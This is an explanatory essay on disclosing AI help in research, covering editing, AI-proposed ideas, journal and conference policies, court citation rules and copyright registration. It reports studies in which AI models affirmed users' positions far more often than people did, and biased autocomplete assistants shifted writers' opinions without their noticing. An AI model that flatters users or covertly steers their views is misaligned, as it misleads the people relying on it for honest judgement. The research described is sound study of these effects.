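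Matsubara adds that authors lose track of which words are theirs. He typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, and after that many rounds with a model, an author may sincerely remember its phrases as their own. He therefore uses AI only for a final check, with the fixed prompt "edit only grave errors, while preserving my writing style", and prints the prompt in his disclosure. He reports that this produces minor changes, such as singular to plural. His disclosure is useful because it gives both the instruction and its effect.

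Whether a model's help counts as editing or drafting should depend on how it changed the text, not on what the author asked for, because readers rely on the claims in the finished text. Still, an author who asks a model to condense a passage or make it more persuasive has more to check than one who asks about commas, and checking requires comparing the text before and after. August and colleagues spent about 30 minutes per paper producing a version with the tool's changes marked, which is a modest amount of time for a document that someone will rely on.

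If the safety officer compares version 2 with her original and restores "may" and her emphasis on staffing, the model has only helped with her English, and Hosseini and colleagues' argument for voluntary disclosure applies. If she claims more than she first did because of the model's suggestions, its contribution is substantive and she should disclose it. She also needs evidence for the stronger claim, since disclosure doesn't justify publishing version 3 when the staffing change might explain the result.

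This approach is hardest on authors who cannot tell that "helps" is a stronger claim than "may help". They need to have someone fluent compare the versions, or disclose that nobody has. That puts an extra burden on the second-language authors Hosseini and colleagues want to protect.

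## Ideas and criticism that leave no text behind

An author can check what an AI edit did by comparing two versions of the text. But when a model proposes the central idea or finds a flaw in the argument, the author may still write every word herself, leaving no AI-edited version to compare.

### Proposing, selecting, framing and criticising

Suppose an ecologist finds that swallows in barns near a growing town raise fewer chicks than they used to. A model could *propose* that new street lights draw insects away from the barns. It could *select* among ten explanations she already had and put street lights first. It could *frame* the question differently by suggesting that she ask why some nests near the town still do well. Or it could *criticise* her draft by pointing out that the council widened several roads the same summer it put up the lights.

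An AI's proposal mainly affects credit, as with the AI-proposed theorem. Its selection and framing are harder for readers to judge because they determine what the researcher didn't study. For example, readers of a paper on street lights can't tell that a model ranked pesticides last.

Criticism usually leaves better evidence. If the objection about the roads is right, it will appear in the paper as a caveat or an extra analysis. The exception is criticism that finds nothing wrong. An author's report that a model found no flaw in the argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes a study in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did, and users often called such models "objective" or "fair".

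Computer scientists also distinguish between these kinds of help. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, AI-proposed hypotheses ranked third of 21 tasks in need for disclosure, scoring 3.54 out of 5. Help with finding a research topic or gap ranked 16th, although the choice of topic can shape a project more than any single hypothesis. The survey didn't cover criticism.

### The comparison with colleagues

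The main argument against disclosing this kind of help is that nobody asks for disclosure when the help comes from a person. A question at a seminar can redirect a project, and the person who asked it gets at most a line of thanks. In their own paper, Mohapatra and Pruthi thank one colleague for feedback on the survey and another for discussions about interpreting the results, without saying what either changed. If that is enough for a colleague, it seems odd to demand more for a chatbot, especially when readers can assess the finished argument for themselves.

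This argument is persuasive for passing remarks, but the customs for large contributions are stricter. Under ICMJE's criteria, a colleague who supplied the central idea would have a claim to be offered authorship, so the comparison supports disclosing an AI's central idea. An acknowledgment also shows readers that someone else took part, whereas most people in the first postcard experiment left the AI out of the author field.

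Readers can also find out more about a colleague's role than about a model's. An editor can ask a named colleague what she suggested, and a colleague who is left out can complain. A model won't complain, and *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no second person who might remember the exchange or have notes on it. A saved chat partly makes up for this, since it records what the model proposed more exactly than most people can recall a conversation.

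Researchers have tested two further differences: one model advises a great many people at once, and its users may not notice or remember what it contributed.

### One adviser for many people

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave writers AI-generated ideas for stories. According to the paper's title, as cited in *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content".

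Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, describe the same problem with product ideas. A model's list of ten fitness products will be inventive, but lists from a hundred separate sessions repeat the same needs and kinds of product. Ideas from independent sessions are less diverse than ideas from independent people. Using different models may not help much. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that ideas from several models clustered together and leaned strongly towards digital technology, even when prompts made individual ideas more novel.

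There is some evidence of this in professional work. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) that started in 2023–2025. They estimated AI use from the wording of each abstract, and measured the abstract's distinctiveness by how far its meaning was from that of everything the same agency had funded the year before. When they compared grants by the same investigator, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH.

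To check whether AI had only made the prose more alike, and not the ideas, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting barely changed their distinctiveness, which suggests that the ideas themselves became more alike. But the drop in distinctiveness is modest, and the study can't show that AI caused it. For example, investigators might rely on AI more when they are writing a safe proposal in a hurry.

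How a model takes part also seems to affect the diversity of people's ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people whose model asked them questions produced more diverse ideas than those who received AI ideas all at once, and their ideas were more diverse after the conversation than before it. A model that made suggestions narrowed the range of people's ideas in the first experiment but not in the second.

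Disclosure can help readers interpret agreement, though disclosure in a single paper won't make anyone's ideas more varied. Three ecologists independently suspecting street lights is a modest reason to take the idea seriously, but if all three got it from the same model, their agreement is closer to one suggestion that three people followed. A famous professor can have the same effect on a field, but readers usually know about that influence.

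### Influence without borrowed words

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 judges, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

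In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined 1,291 of those writing sessions to see how the influence worked. The odds that people wrote about a topic were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested something on it, and still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves. Part of this association may run the other way, because autocomplete continues what a writer has started, so a person already writing about loneliness would see suggestions about loneliness. The researchers don't claim that the analysis is strictly causal.

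Their interviews with 19 other writers make the influence easier to believe. One said that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind without the suggestions. Another disliked the assistant's positive view of social media and argued against it, so even the rejected suggestions helped set the topic. A third denied being influenced, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

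*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger 2026 study that tested this kind of influence directly. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group had autocomplete that favoured standardised testing, another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a third had no help. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the group without help, and the list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words.

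The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. Their views again moved towards the AI's, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Warnings may work better when a task has a right answer. They helped people classifying tissue samples, according to the title of one study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

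AI can also influence people who don't think of themselves as using it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw none did.

All these experiments used AI text that took a side, mostly on public issues, and the autocomplete studies measured opinions soon after people wrote. We can't infer much from them about how far an ordinary chatbot would change an engineer's judgement about a bridge. But they do show that an author's sincere denial is weak evidence that AI had no influence.

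### Forgetting whose idea it was

Even people who knowingly take an idea from AI may later forget that they did. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For half the problems, they took the ideas from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, using the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where each idea and sentence had come from. The table gives the study's estimates of how often they were right.

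| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row matches the test case in which AI proposes the idea and a human writes every word. Participants chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. They scored 37.7%, which means they usually claimed the AI's idea as their own, even though they had pasted it from the chatbot themselves. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and did not predict whether they were right.

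Participants saw only the finished sentence, and many said they used its style as a clue, since a sentence in one's own words looks like one's own idea. This makes the experiment a less pure test of memory, but an author rereading her own paper is in a similar position. But these were 40 quick ideas produced for pay, and a researcher would probably remember more about a hypothesis she spent a year testing.

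People also made the opposite mistake. When AI had written up their own ideas, they credited the AI with those ideas about a third of the time. Disclosures written from memory can therefore give AI too much credit as well as too little.

### What a rule can ask for

People can't disclose an influence they didn't notice. A rule requiring them to would put honest authors in breach and encourage stock denials. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 95 submissions to the same conference contained an identical statement that the model "was not involved in the ideation". That may be true of many of the papers, but nothing in the wording shows that any of the authors checked.

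Asking authors about specific events is more reasonable than asking whether AI influenced their thinking, which they cannot answer. An author who kept her chats can say whether she asked a model for hypotheses, for a choice between options or for criticism. Notes made at the time should record the date, what she asked, what the model had seen, what it suggested and what she did with the suggestions. She should also write down her own ideas before opening the chat, because they will be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

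Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, propose that a disclosure could state which AI outputs the authors accepted or rejected. In their own statement, which is unusually open about ideas, they say they used ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm structures and "explore alternative framings", and often rejected or rewrote the results. But readers can't tell whether the AI suggested organising the paper around four types of research lab, which a one-sentence note written at the time could have settled.

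Saved conversations can also provide a fuller account. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes R. Hollós's method for turning a chat record into a short report. The report numbers the turns with real content, quotes the human exactly, and lists the human and AI contributions to each turning point in separate columns. The human first decides how much to keep private, including any brainstormed ideas that aren't ready to share.

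A full record can reveal influence that the user missed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traces how people and AI shape a project's goal as they talk, instead of looking for AI words in the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes research of this kind in which AI had little effect on the overall direction but more on small decisions that users didn't always recognise. It also warns that a trace of influence can't settle who deserves credit or is responsible. A disclosure rule still needs a threshold, such as what a disciplinary peer would reasonably need to know. For most work, notes on ideas and objections that changed the question, the hypothesis or the conclusion would be enough.

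### Five hypotheses, one test

Suppose the ecologist writes down her own two explanations for the missing chicks, pesticides and cats, and then asks a model for more. It suggests five:

1. Pesticides have reduced the supply of insects.
2. New metal roofs overheat the nests.
3. Street lights draw insects away from the barns.
4. Parasites survive in old nests.
5. Building work has dried up the mud that swallows need for nests.

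She chooses the third because the council has records of when it installed each light. She compares barns before and after the lights went up, using barns with no new lights as a control, and finds that the lit barns lost more chicks.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI in information theory, recommends crediting the components of a result separately and holds that human checking doesn't change where an argument came from. By that standard, the hypothesis is still the model's contribution after she has tested it, and her contributions are choosing it and designing the test.

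Whether the idea's origin affects reliability depends on what she had given the model. If she had pasted in her results for each barn, the model might have suggested street lights because the counts near them were low. Testing the idea on the same counts would then be circular, and she would need new data. This problem wouldn't arise if she had described only the general decline.

Readers also need to know how many of the ideas she tested. Suppose all five were false and she tested each one independently, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The chance of at least one apparent success would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The same would be true of five ideas from colleagues, but a model can supply 50 in a minute, and testing 50 false ideas would raise the chance to about 92%.

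When she asks the model to criticise her draft, it raises the widened roads. She repeats the analysis using only roads that the council lit but didn't widen, and the effect shrinks by half, so she weakens her conclusion. Readers can judge the new analysis without knowing who prompted it, but the objection changed the conclusion, and it takes only one sentence to report. Her disclosure could read:

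> The street-light hypothesis was one of five that an AI model proposed before it had seen our data. We chose it because installation dates were available, and tested no others. The model also pointed out that road widening might explain the result, so we added an analysis and weakened our conclusion.

In the published version she would name the model and the date. She doesn't need to list the four untested ideas, but she should keep them in her notes in case a reviewer asks why she passed over a more plausible one. If street lights had been on her own list before she opened the chat, she could leave out the first sentence, and the list would be her evidence that the idea was hers.

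## What journals require authors to disclose

Some journals would welcome the ecologist's statement that an AI model proposed her hypothesis, while others might reject her paper because of it. Journals agree that an AI system cannot be an author, but they agree much less on which uses of AI to ban, which ones authors must report, and where in the paper a disclosure should go.

### From banning AI authors to asking what AI did

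Sakhnovsky writes in *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?* that many research articles already listed ChatGPT as an author at the start of 2023. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics responded that AI tools cannot be authors, partly because they can't handle conflicts of interest or manage copyright. It asked authors to name any AI tool in the methods section and explain how they used it. The World Association of Medical Editors wanted more detail, including every prompt an author had used to generate new text. Chigwada and Ngulube (2026) describe both positions in *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*.

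According to Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, the *Science* journals at first banned authors from using AI to write articles, but later allowed AI-generated content if authors cited it. Several journals and conferences introduced new bans on particular uses in 2026, after a period when disclosure seemed likely to replace bans everywhere.

### What ICMJE asks for

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask at submission whether authors used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the appropriate section of the manuscript. They should also name the tool and its purpose, according to the opening of the new section.

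Neither passage exempts grammar correction, so on a literal reading, an author who used a chatbot to fix commas should report it in both places. Few journals require this. *JAMA* is a member of the ICMJE, but its publisher exempts grammar checks.

ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may require corrective action and "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", but it doesn't specify the circumstances. Presumably an author who conceals that a model ran the analysis is at more risk than one who forgets to mention that a model corrected the punctuation. Because the duty to disclose is broad and the penalty is undefined, authors have to guess how cases between these two would be treated.

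### Three ways to exempt editing

Publishers that exempt AI editing from disclosure differ on how much they exempt. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, had a particularly generous *copy-editing exemption*, a rule that authors need not disclose AI corrections to grammar, spelling and style. In March 2026, its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* still included this exemption, which also covered wording changes that improved readability, but not "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation". Authors also had to agree that the edits reflected their original work.

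By August the publisher had a new framework, set out in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), which sorts AI uses by risk. Green uses, such as polishing language, don't influence scholarly judgement. Amber uses, which include "extensive copy editing", may influence interpretation or emphasis. Red uses are not permitted. The publisher's current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* states that authors should declare AI copy-editing, which reverses the exemption. But the only comment on disclosure in the framework's entry for green uses is that it "enhances trust and transparency", so an author who read only the framework could conclude that disclosing language polishing is optional.

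Sage's disclosure rule for editing depends on the tool. Chigwada and Ngulube, who examined four publishers' policies in late 2025, report that Sage required authors to disclose generative tools such as ChatGPT but not assistive tools such as Grammarly. Authors can follow this rule easily because they know which program they used. But if two authors accepted the same correction to the same sentence, one from Grammarly and the other from ChatGPT, only the ChatGPT user would have to disclose it.

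Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* instead bases disclosure on the kind of change made to the text. Authors need not declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but should disclose substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of the text. This is a better guide to what AI did, but it misses some of the edits that matter most. In the hospital example, changing "may help" to "helps" strengthened the claim but barely altered the sentence structure.

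### The JAMA Network's three groups

The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and its sister journals, updated its rules on AI use in August 2026. The rules include a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The version of the table below follows RheumNow's summary for rheumatologists, *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026).

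| Rule | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| No disclosure needed | Checking grammar and spelling |
| Allowed with disclosure | Preparing a manuscript, searching the literature, translating, carrying out research, charting results |
| Barred | Generating or formatting references |
| Barred | Drafting opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments |
| Barred | Creating or manipulating clinical images, illustrations, video or audio, unless this is part of a disclosed research method |
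| Barred | Helping to write replies to reviewers and editors |

When authors have to disclose AI use, they must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates they used it, and how and where they used it. They must also include a *responsibility statement*, a sentence in which the human authors accept full responsibility for the work. The RheumNow article would not meet this standard itself, because its author discloses having used AI "to research and organize this content" and accepts responsibility for its accuracy but doesn't name the tool.

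The rules depend on the type of article as well as the task. Authors may use a model to help draft a research paper if they disclose it, but not to draft a letter responding to that paper.

### The same conduct at different journals

Two other policies differ more in what they allow. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* allows AI in the writing process only to improve readability and language, and requires authors to declare this use. It also forbids authors to let AI replace "key researcher tasks such as producing scientific insights". In 2026 the ICLR conference, one of the largest in machine learning, required authors to disclose any use of a language model but allowed far more. Its organisers considered the possibility that a model might produce an entire piece of research, and asked only that a human author be accountable for it.

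The next table applies these policies to three of the six test cases, assuming the work is a research paper and the author used a chatbot.

| Policy | AI rewrites paragraphs for clarity | AI translates the text | AI proposes the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Disclose | Disclose | Probably disclose |
| Springer Nature | Disclose, though often exempt until 2026 | Disclose | Disclose; barred if presented as a human's idea |
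| Sage | Disclose | Disclose | Probably disclose |
| Elsevier | Disclose if sentence structure or organisation changes substantively | Probably disclose | Describe in the methods |
| JAMA Network | Probably disclose | Disclose | Probably disclose |
| Royal Society | Disclose | Disclose, if translation counts as language help | Probably barred |
| ICLR 2026 | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |

An author who had ChatGPT rewrite a few paragraphs for clarity and didn't disclose it could have complied with Springer Nature's rules in March 2026. The same omission would breach the Royal Society's rules, and its journals may retract an article if they later discover undisclosed AI use. Sage would require the author to disclose using ChatGPT, but not using an assistive tool to make the same changes.

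Translation causes less disagreement, at least for research papers. Taylor & Francis welcomes AI help for authors writing in a non-native language. The JAMA Network's rules are harder to apply to opinion pieces. If a doctor writes a letter to the editor in Spanish and has a model translate it, the model has written every English word without drafting the argument. As RheumNow summarizes them, the rules permit AI translation with disclosure and bar AI-drafted letters, but the summary doesn't indicate which rule takes priority. The doctor would do well to ask the editor before submitting.

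The policies conflict most over whether AI may supply a paper's central idea. At a Springer Nature journal, the ecologist could report that a model proposed the street-light hypothesis, and she would break the rules only if she presented the hypothesis as her own. At a Royal Society journal, the same disclosure could be evidence of a prohibited use. She might argue that the model didn't replace her scientific insight, since she chose one hypothesis from five and designed the test, but the editors would decide. Taylor & Francis welcomes AI for "enhancing idea generation and exploration".

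### Why journals ban some uses outright

Disclosing that AI generated the references would not help readers much, because they would still have to look up every one. According to RheumNow, JAMA Network editors had seen a growing number of submissions with invented citations, some crediting real authors with papers that don't exist. Authors also lose little from the ban, because ordinary reference managers can format a bibliography without introducing false citations.

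The reason for banning AI-drafted opinion pieces is different. Readers want to know what someone with relevant experience thinks, and a fluent letter used to be some evidence that its author had thought about the subject. RheumNow reports a surge in opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic, and editors presume AI helped draft them. The ban treats AI drafting as a rough sign that the author lacks expertise, so it will also exclude a specialist who dictates a detailed argument and has a model turn it into prose.

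Images such as clinical photographs are evidence of what was there, and disclosing an alteration does not make the altered image accurate. The JAMA Network still allows uniform changes to brightness or contrast if authors disclose the software and keep the originals.

Bans on uploading confidential manuscripts exist because the upload itself does the harm, and disclosing it later cannot undo it. Conferences have started to punish reviewers who misuse AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the machine-learning conference ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on AI.

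Springer Nature's red category includes both uses that are wrong in themselves and uses that are wrong because the author hid them. Fabricating data is wrong even when disclosed. The category also includes "Using an LLM to generate core research reasoning without disclosure", where the words "without disclosure" suggest that disclosure could make the use acceptable. These two kinds of use need different rules. If a journal bans something it would tolerate when disclosed, honest authors have a reason not to disclose it, because doing so would mean admitting to a violation.

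### How one conference enforced a ban

NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results. In 2026 the track's organisers required humans to write these papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". At submission, authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule.

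NeurIPS organisers say they introduced the ban because AI-generated text can depart from what its authors meant, and because submitting it makes unpaid reviewers do the checking. A careful author might verify every line, but reviewers can't tell that from the text. The organisers didn't think they could rely on authors' declarations because so many submissions appeared to break the rule.

They checked the papers with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. They divided each paper into passages of about 100 words, and its score was the percentage of passages that the program flagged. They then rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, without review:

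- 77 papers with a score of at least 90%;
- 79 papers with a score of at least 80% and a further warning sign, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors;
- 22 papers with a score of at least 50% whose authors had declared that they used no AI, or had declared nothing.

Under these thresholds, a truthful disclosure could have made a difference only to the last 22. The others had scores high enough for rejection whatever their authors declared, so for them the policy was in practice a ban rather than a duty to disclose.

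Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% and had no other warning sign. Their authors could avoid rejection by supplying a version history with a draft from before they used AI, a draft from after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no substantive content and that people had checked its edits.

The organisers had tested Pangram on passages from ten papers published before ChatGPT. It flagged none of the passages after permitted edits such as proofreading, but did flag text from clearly forbidden uses. That sample is too small to measure Pangram's error rate, and the organisers concede that they often could not tell responsible authors from the rest.

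The NeurIPS rule treats AI-proposed ideas oddly. It allows AI "in the research that leads to the final paper", so an author could take the central idea from a model, write every word and pass the check. But if the author also had a model polish the prose and was then asked for evidence, they would need an early draft showing that they had developed the paper's substance "independent of AI". The appeal could then fail because of an idea that the rule permits.

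In November 2025, ICLR's organisers announced that they would enforce its disclosure rule by rejecting papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. They used detection programs only to select papers for senior reviewers to examine, and promised to act only when a reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This protects authors from a program's mistakes, but an author who hid extensive AI use and left no such errors would probably avoid rejection under the rule.

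### When editors want a disclosure, and how much they want

Written rules leave much to an editor's judgement. Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 editors between January and May 2025. Fourteen worked at journals of health professions education, which publish research on training doctors and other clinicians, and four at general medical journals. Half of the 18 were editors-in-chief.

They disagreed about what counts as substantial AI use, but they didn't think authors needed to disclose help with spelling or grammar because such tools had "been around forever", as one put it. Another suspected that some authors disclose nothing because they don't know where the threshold is or what will make an editor suspicious.

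The editors agreed more on the basics of a sufficient disclosure, with most expecting the name of the tool, the task it did and a responsibility statement. Beyond that, some wanted as much detail as possible, while others wanted the detail to match the AI's influence on the content. One editor wouldn't care about the prompt for a summary abstract but would be interested in it if AI had drafted the discussion section.

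Some also wanted enough information to reproduce the work, while others thought this impossible because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

More detailed disclosures sometimes raised editors' trust in an author and sometimes lowered it. One editor praised a disclosure that described each use of AI and explained how the authors had evaluated the output. But editors also recognised that a full account gives a journal more to object to. "I think we're talking out of both sides of our mouth," one said. This editor described a form that promised ticking the AI box would not affect the decision, but had seen colleagues single out papers for discussion because the authors had used AI.

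Lingard and colleagues advise authors to describe how they checked the AI's output, not just say that they did. In their example, the authors searched a medical database themselves, read the main sources and corrected the AI's text where it oversimplified them. An editor would learn much more from that description than from a standard responsibility statement.

The study sought out editors who were familiar with AI, so editors who are warier of it may have stricter expectations. Many of the education editors had seen few disclosures, and all the interviews took place before the 2026 rules. The study is good evidence that experienced editors disagreed, but it can't show how common each view is.

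### Who sees the disclosure

An author can disclose AI use to editors without telling anyone else. Many editors in the study described a yes-or-no question in the submission system, with a box for details. Nearly half didn't know how their own journal's system collected this information, and most believed peer reviewers could not see the answer. An author who fills in the form may therefore wrongly assume that reviewers know about the AI use.

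Editors may also want more than a description of the AI use. The Royal Society's journals can ask authors for their prompts and outputs, and may reject a paper if the authors can't supply them. The public-health researcher who deleted her conversation about the bus timetable could have her paper rejected for this reason, even if she described the conversation accurately. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* recommends telling editors everything and readers only what matters, but letting readers request what the editor received. Disclosure would then depend less on the editor's idea of what matters.

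Journals also differ on where the disclosure should appear. The JAMA Network puts most of it in the acknowledgements, with AI research methods described in the methods section and AI-made charts explained in their captions. Elsevier has a separate declaration for manuscript preparation. Lingard and colleagues report that editors prefer the methods section, or another relevant section, to the acknowledgements. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for its 2027 conference requires a section on AI use and doesn't count it towards the page limit, so authors don't have to cut scientific content to make room for it.

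Springer Nature's current arrangement is a sensible compromise. Authors describe AI used in the research in the methods section, next to the step it affected. In a declaration at the end of the paper, they disclose AI help with the manuscript, refer readers to the methods for other uses, and confirm that they are accountable. Readers can check the declaration to see whether AI was used at all, and will find the disclosure about any analysis beside it.

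Ideas and criticism are harder to place in this arrangement. Methods sections usually begin once the authors have a hypothesis, so readers don't look there to find out who thought of it. The ecologist could explain in the methods that the model proposed street lights before it saw her data, since this affects how to interpret the test. The objection about road widening belongs beside the extra analysis it prompted. If she put both only in a declaration at the end, readers would have to work out which results they concerned.

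## What courts, copyright offices and software projects require

Journal readers want to know how the authors did the research. Judges, copyright examiners, software maintainers and consultants' clients want AI disclosure for other reasons, if they want it at all, so they set different thresholds for it. In many courts, a lawyer can file a brief with AI-written paragraphs without disclosing them, as long as the paragraphs are accurate. But a novelist who registers a book with the same amount of AI text must exclude that text from the copyright claim.

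### Disclosing AI use or certifying the citations

Courts began to worry about AI after *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database, lists court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had made up, usually citations. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a legal-software vendor, reports that the number had roughly tripled to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Because the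 database only includes court decisions, it omits invented citations that nobody noticed and can't be used to work out what share of filings contain one.

Some courts require people to disclose AI use in filings. A June 2023 order by Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, requires anyone who used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing to disclose it and certify that every citation is accurate. The Federal Court of Canada requires parties to declare only content that AI generated, not suggestions or criticism that a person considered and then acted on. A lawyer who changed an argument because a model found a flaw in it would have to disclose this to Baylson but not to the Canadian court.

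Other courts ask only about accuracy. In 2026 Florida changed its court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This rule applies whether or not they used AI. In its AI policy, in force since January 2025, the Illinois Supreme Court explicitly rejects requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in their pleadings.

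The argument for disclosure is that a citation invented by AI looks like a real one, with a plausible case name, court and date. Disclosing that AI helped with a brief gives the judge and the other side a reason to look up the cases before relying on them. Writing the disclosure may also remind the lawyer to check them.

Opponents reply that lawyers already have this duty. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. Disclosure could also show the other side part of how a lawyer prepared the case, which US law generally protects. And it is hard to define which AI use a lawyer should disclose, since legal research databases now have AI built in.

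Those databases also make mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve documents before they answer. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have a 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%, chance of getting at least one bad answer. The tools have changed since then, but a lawyer who avoids chatbots may still need to check AI output, and a disclosure rule that people take to be about ChatGPT would miss that output.

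For invented citations, certification is the better rule because it addresses the fault itself and doesn't require anyone to define AI. But it is not a strong safeguard, since Rule 11 already applied to the *Mata* lawyers, and someone who doesn't check the cases can sign another certificate just as carelessly. A specific certificate mainly helps by reminding people what to check and making a false signature easier to punish.

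The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has different AI rules for legal submissions and witness evidence. Under its practice note on generative AI, in force since February 2025, lawyers may use AI to help write submissions but must verify that the authorities they cite exist, are accurate and are relevant. They may not use AI to generate the content of affidavits or witness statements, which must state that it was not used this way. The court can check a legal argument against the law, whoever wrote it. But a witness statement is supposed to contain what the witness remembers, in the witness's own words, and a model could replace those words with more convincing ones without introducing an error the court could find.

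### What lawyers must tell their clients

Clients can have reasons to know about AI use that a court lacks. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. It doesn't require lawyers to tell clients about every use, but they must do so in several situations:

- the client asks, or the terms of the engagement require it;
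- the lawyer wants to enter confidential information about the case into a tool that may learn from it;
- the AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle;
- the AI use affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee.

If the tool may learn from what the lawyer enters, the client must give informed consent beforehand. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. For significant decisions, the opinion reasons that clients would reasonably want to know whether their lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to a machine. This resembles the test of delegated judgement in the global consultation on research.

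If a lawyer recommends a settlement partly because a model estimated a 30% chance of winning at trial, the client should be told about the estimate before deciding, because the client will bear the consequences. Neither Baylson's order nor Florida's rule applies, since the estimate never appears in a court filing. The opinion would probably not require disclosure if the lawyer had used the model only to tidy the settlement letter, in a tool that kept the text confidential.

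The opinion is advisory, and each US state has its own binding rules. A state's disciplinary authority can punish a lawyer who breaks them, even if everything the lawyer filed was accurate.

### What a copyright claim must leave out

The US Copyright Office asks about AI because only human authorship can support a copyright claim. Its March 2023 registration guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. Applicants must also exclude from the claim any AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis* (too small to matter). In a webinar that June, the Office explained that material exceeds this threshold if it would have been creative enough for copyright had a person made it. For example, applicants would have to exclude a page of AI-written description, but not a corrected comma or a short phrase.

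The US Copyright Office treats AI that assists human expression differently from AI that generates the expression, because assistance leaves the human's own expression in the work. According to its January 2025 report on copyrightability, using AI to brainstorm or outline a book doesn't affect an author's copyright if she consults the output and then writes the text herself. When someone merely prompts a model for a chapter, the model determines the chapter's expression, and the Office doesn't think prompts alone currently give people enough control over the result to be its authors.

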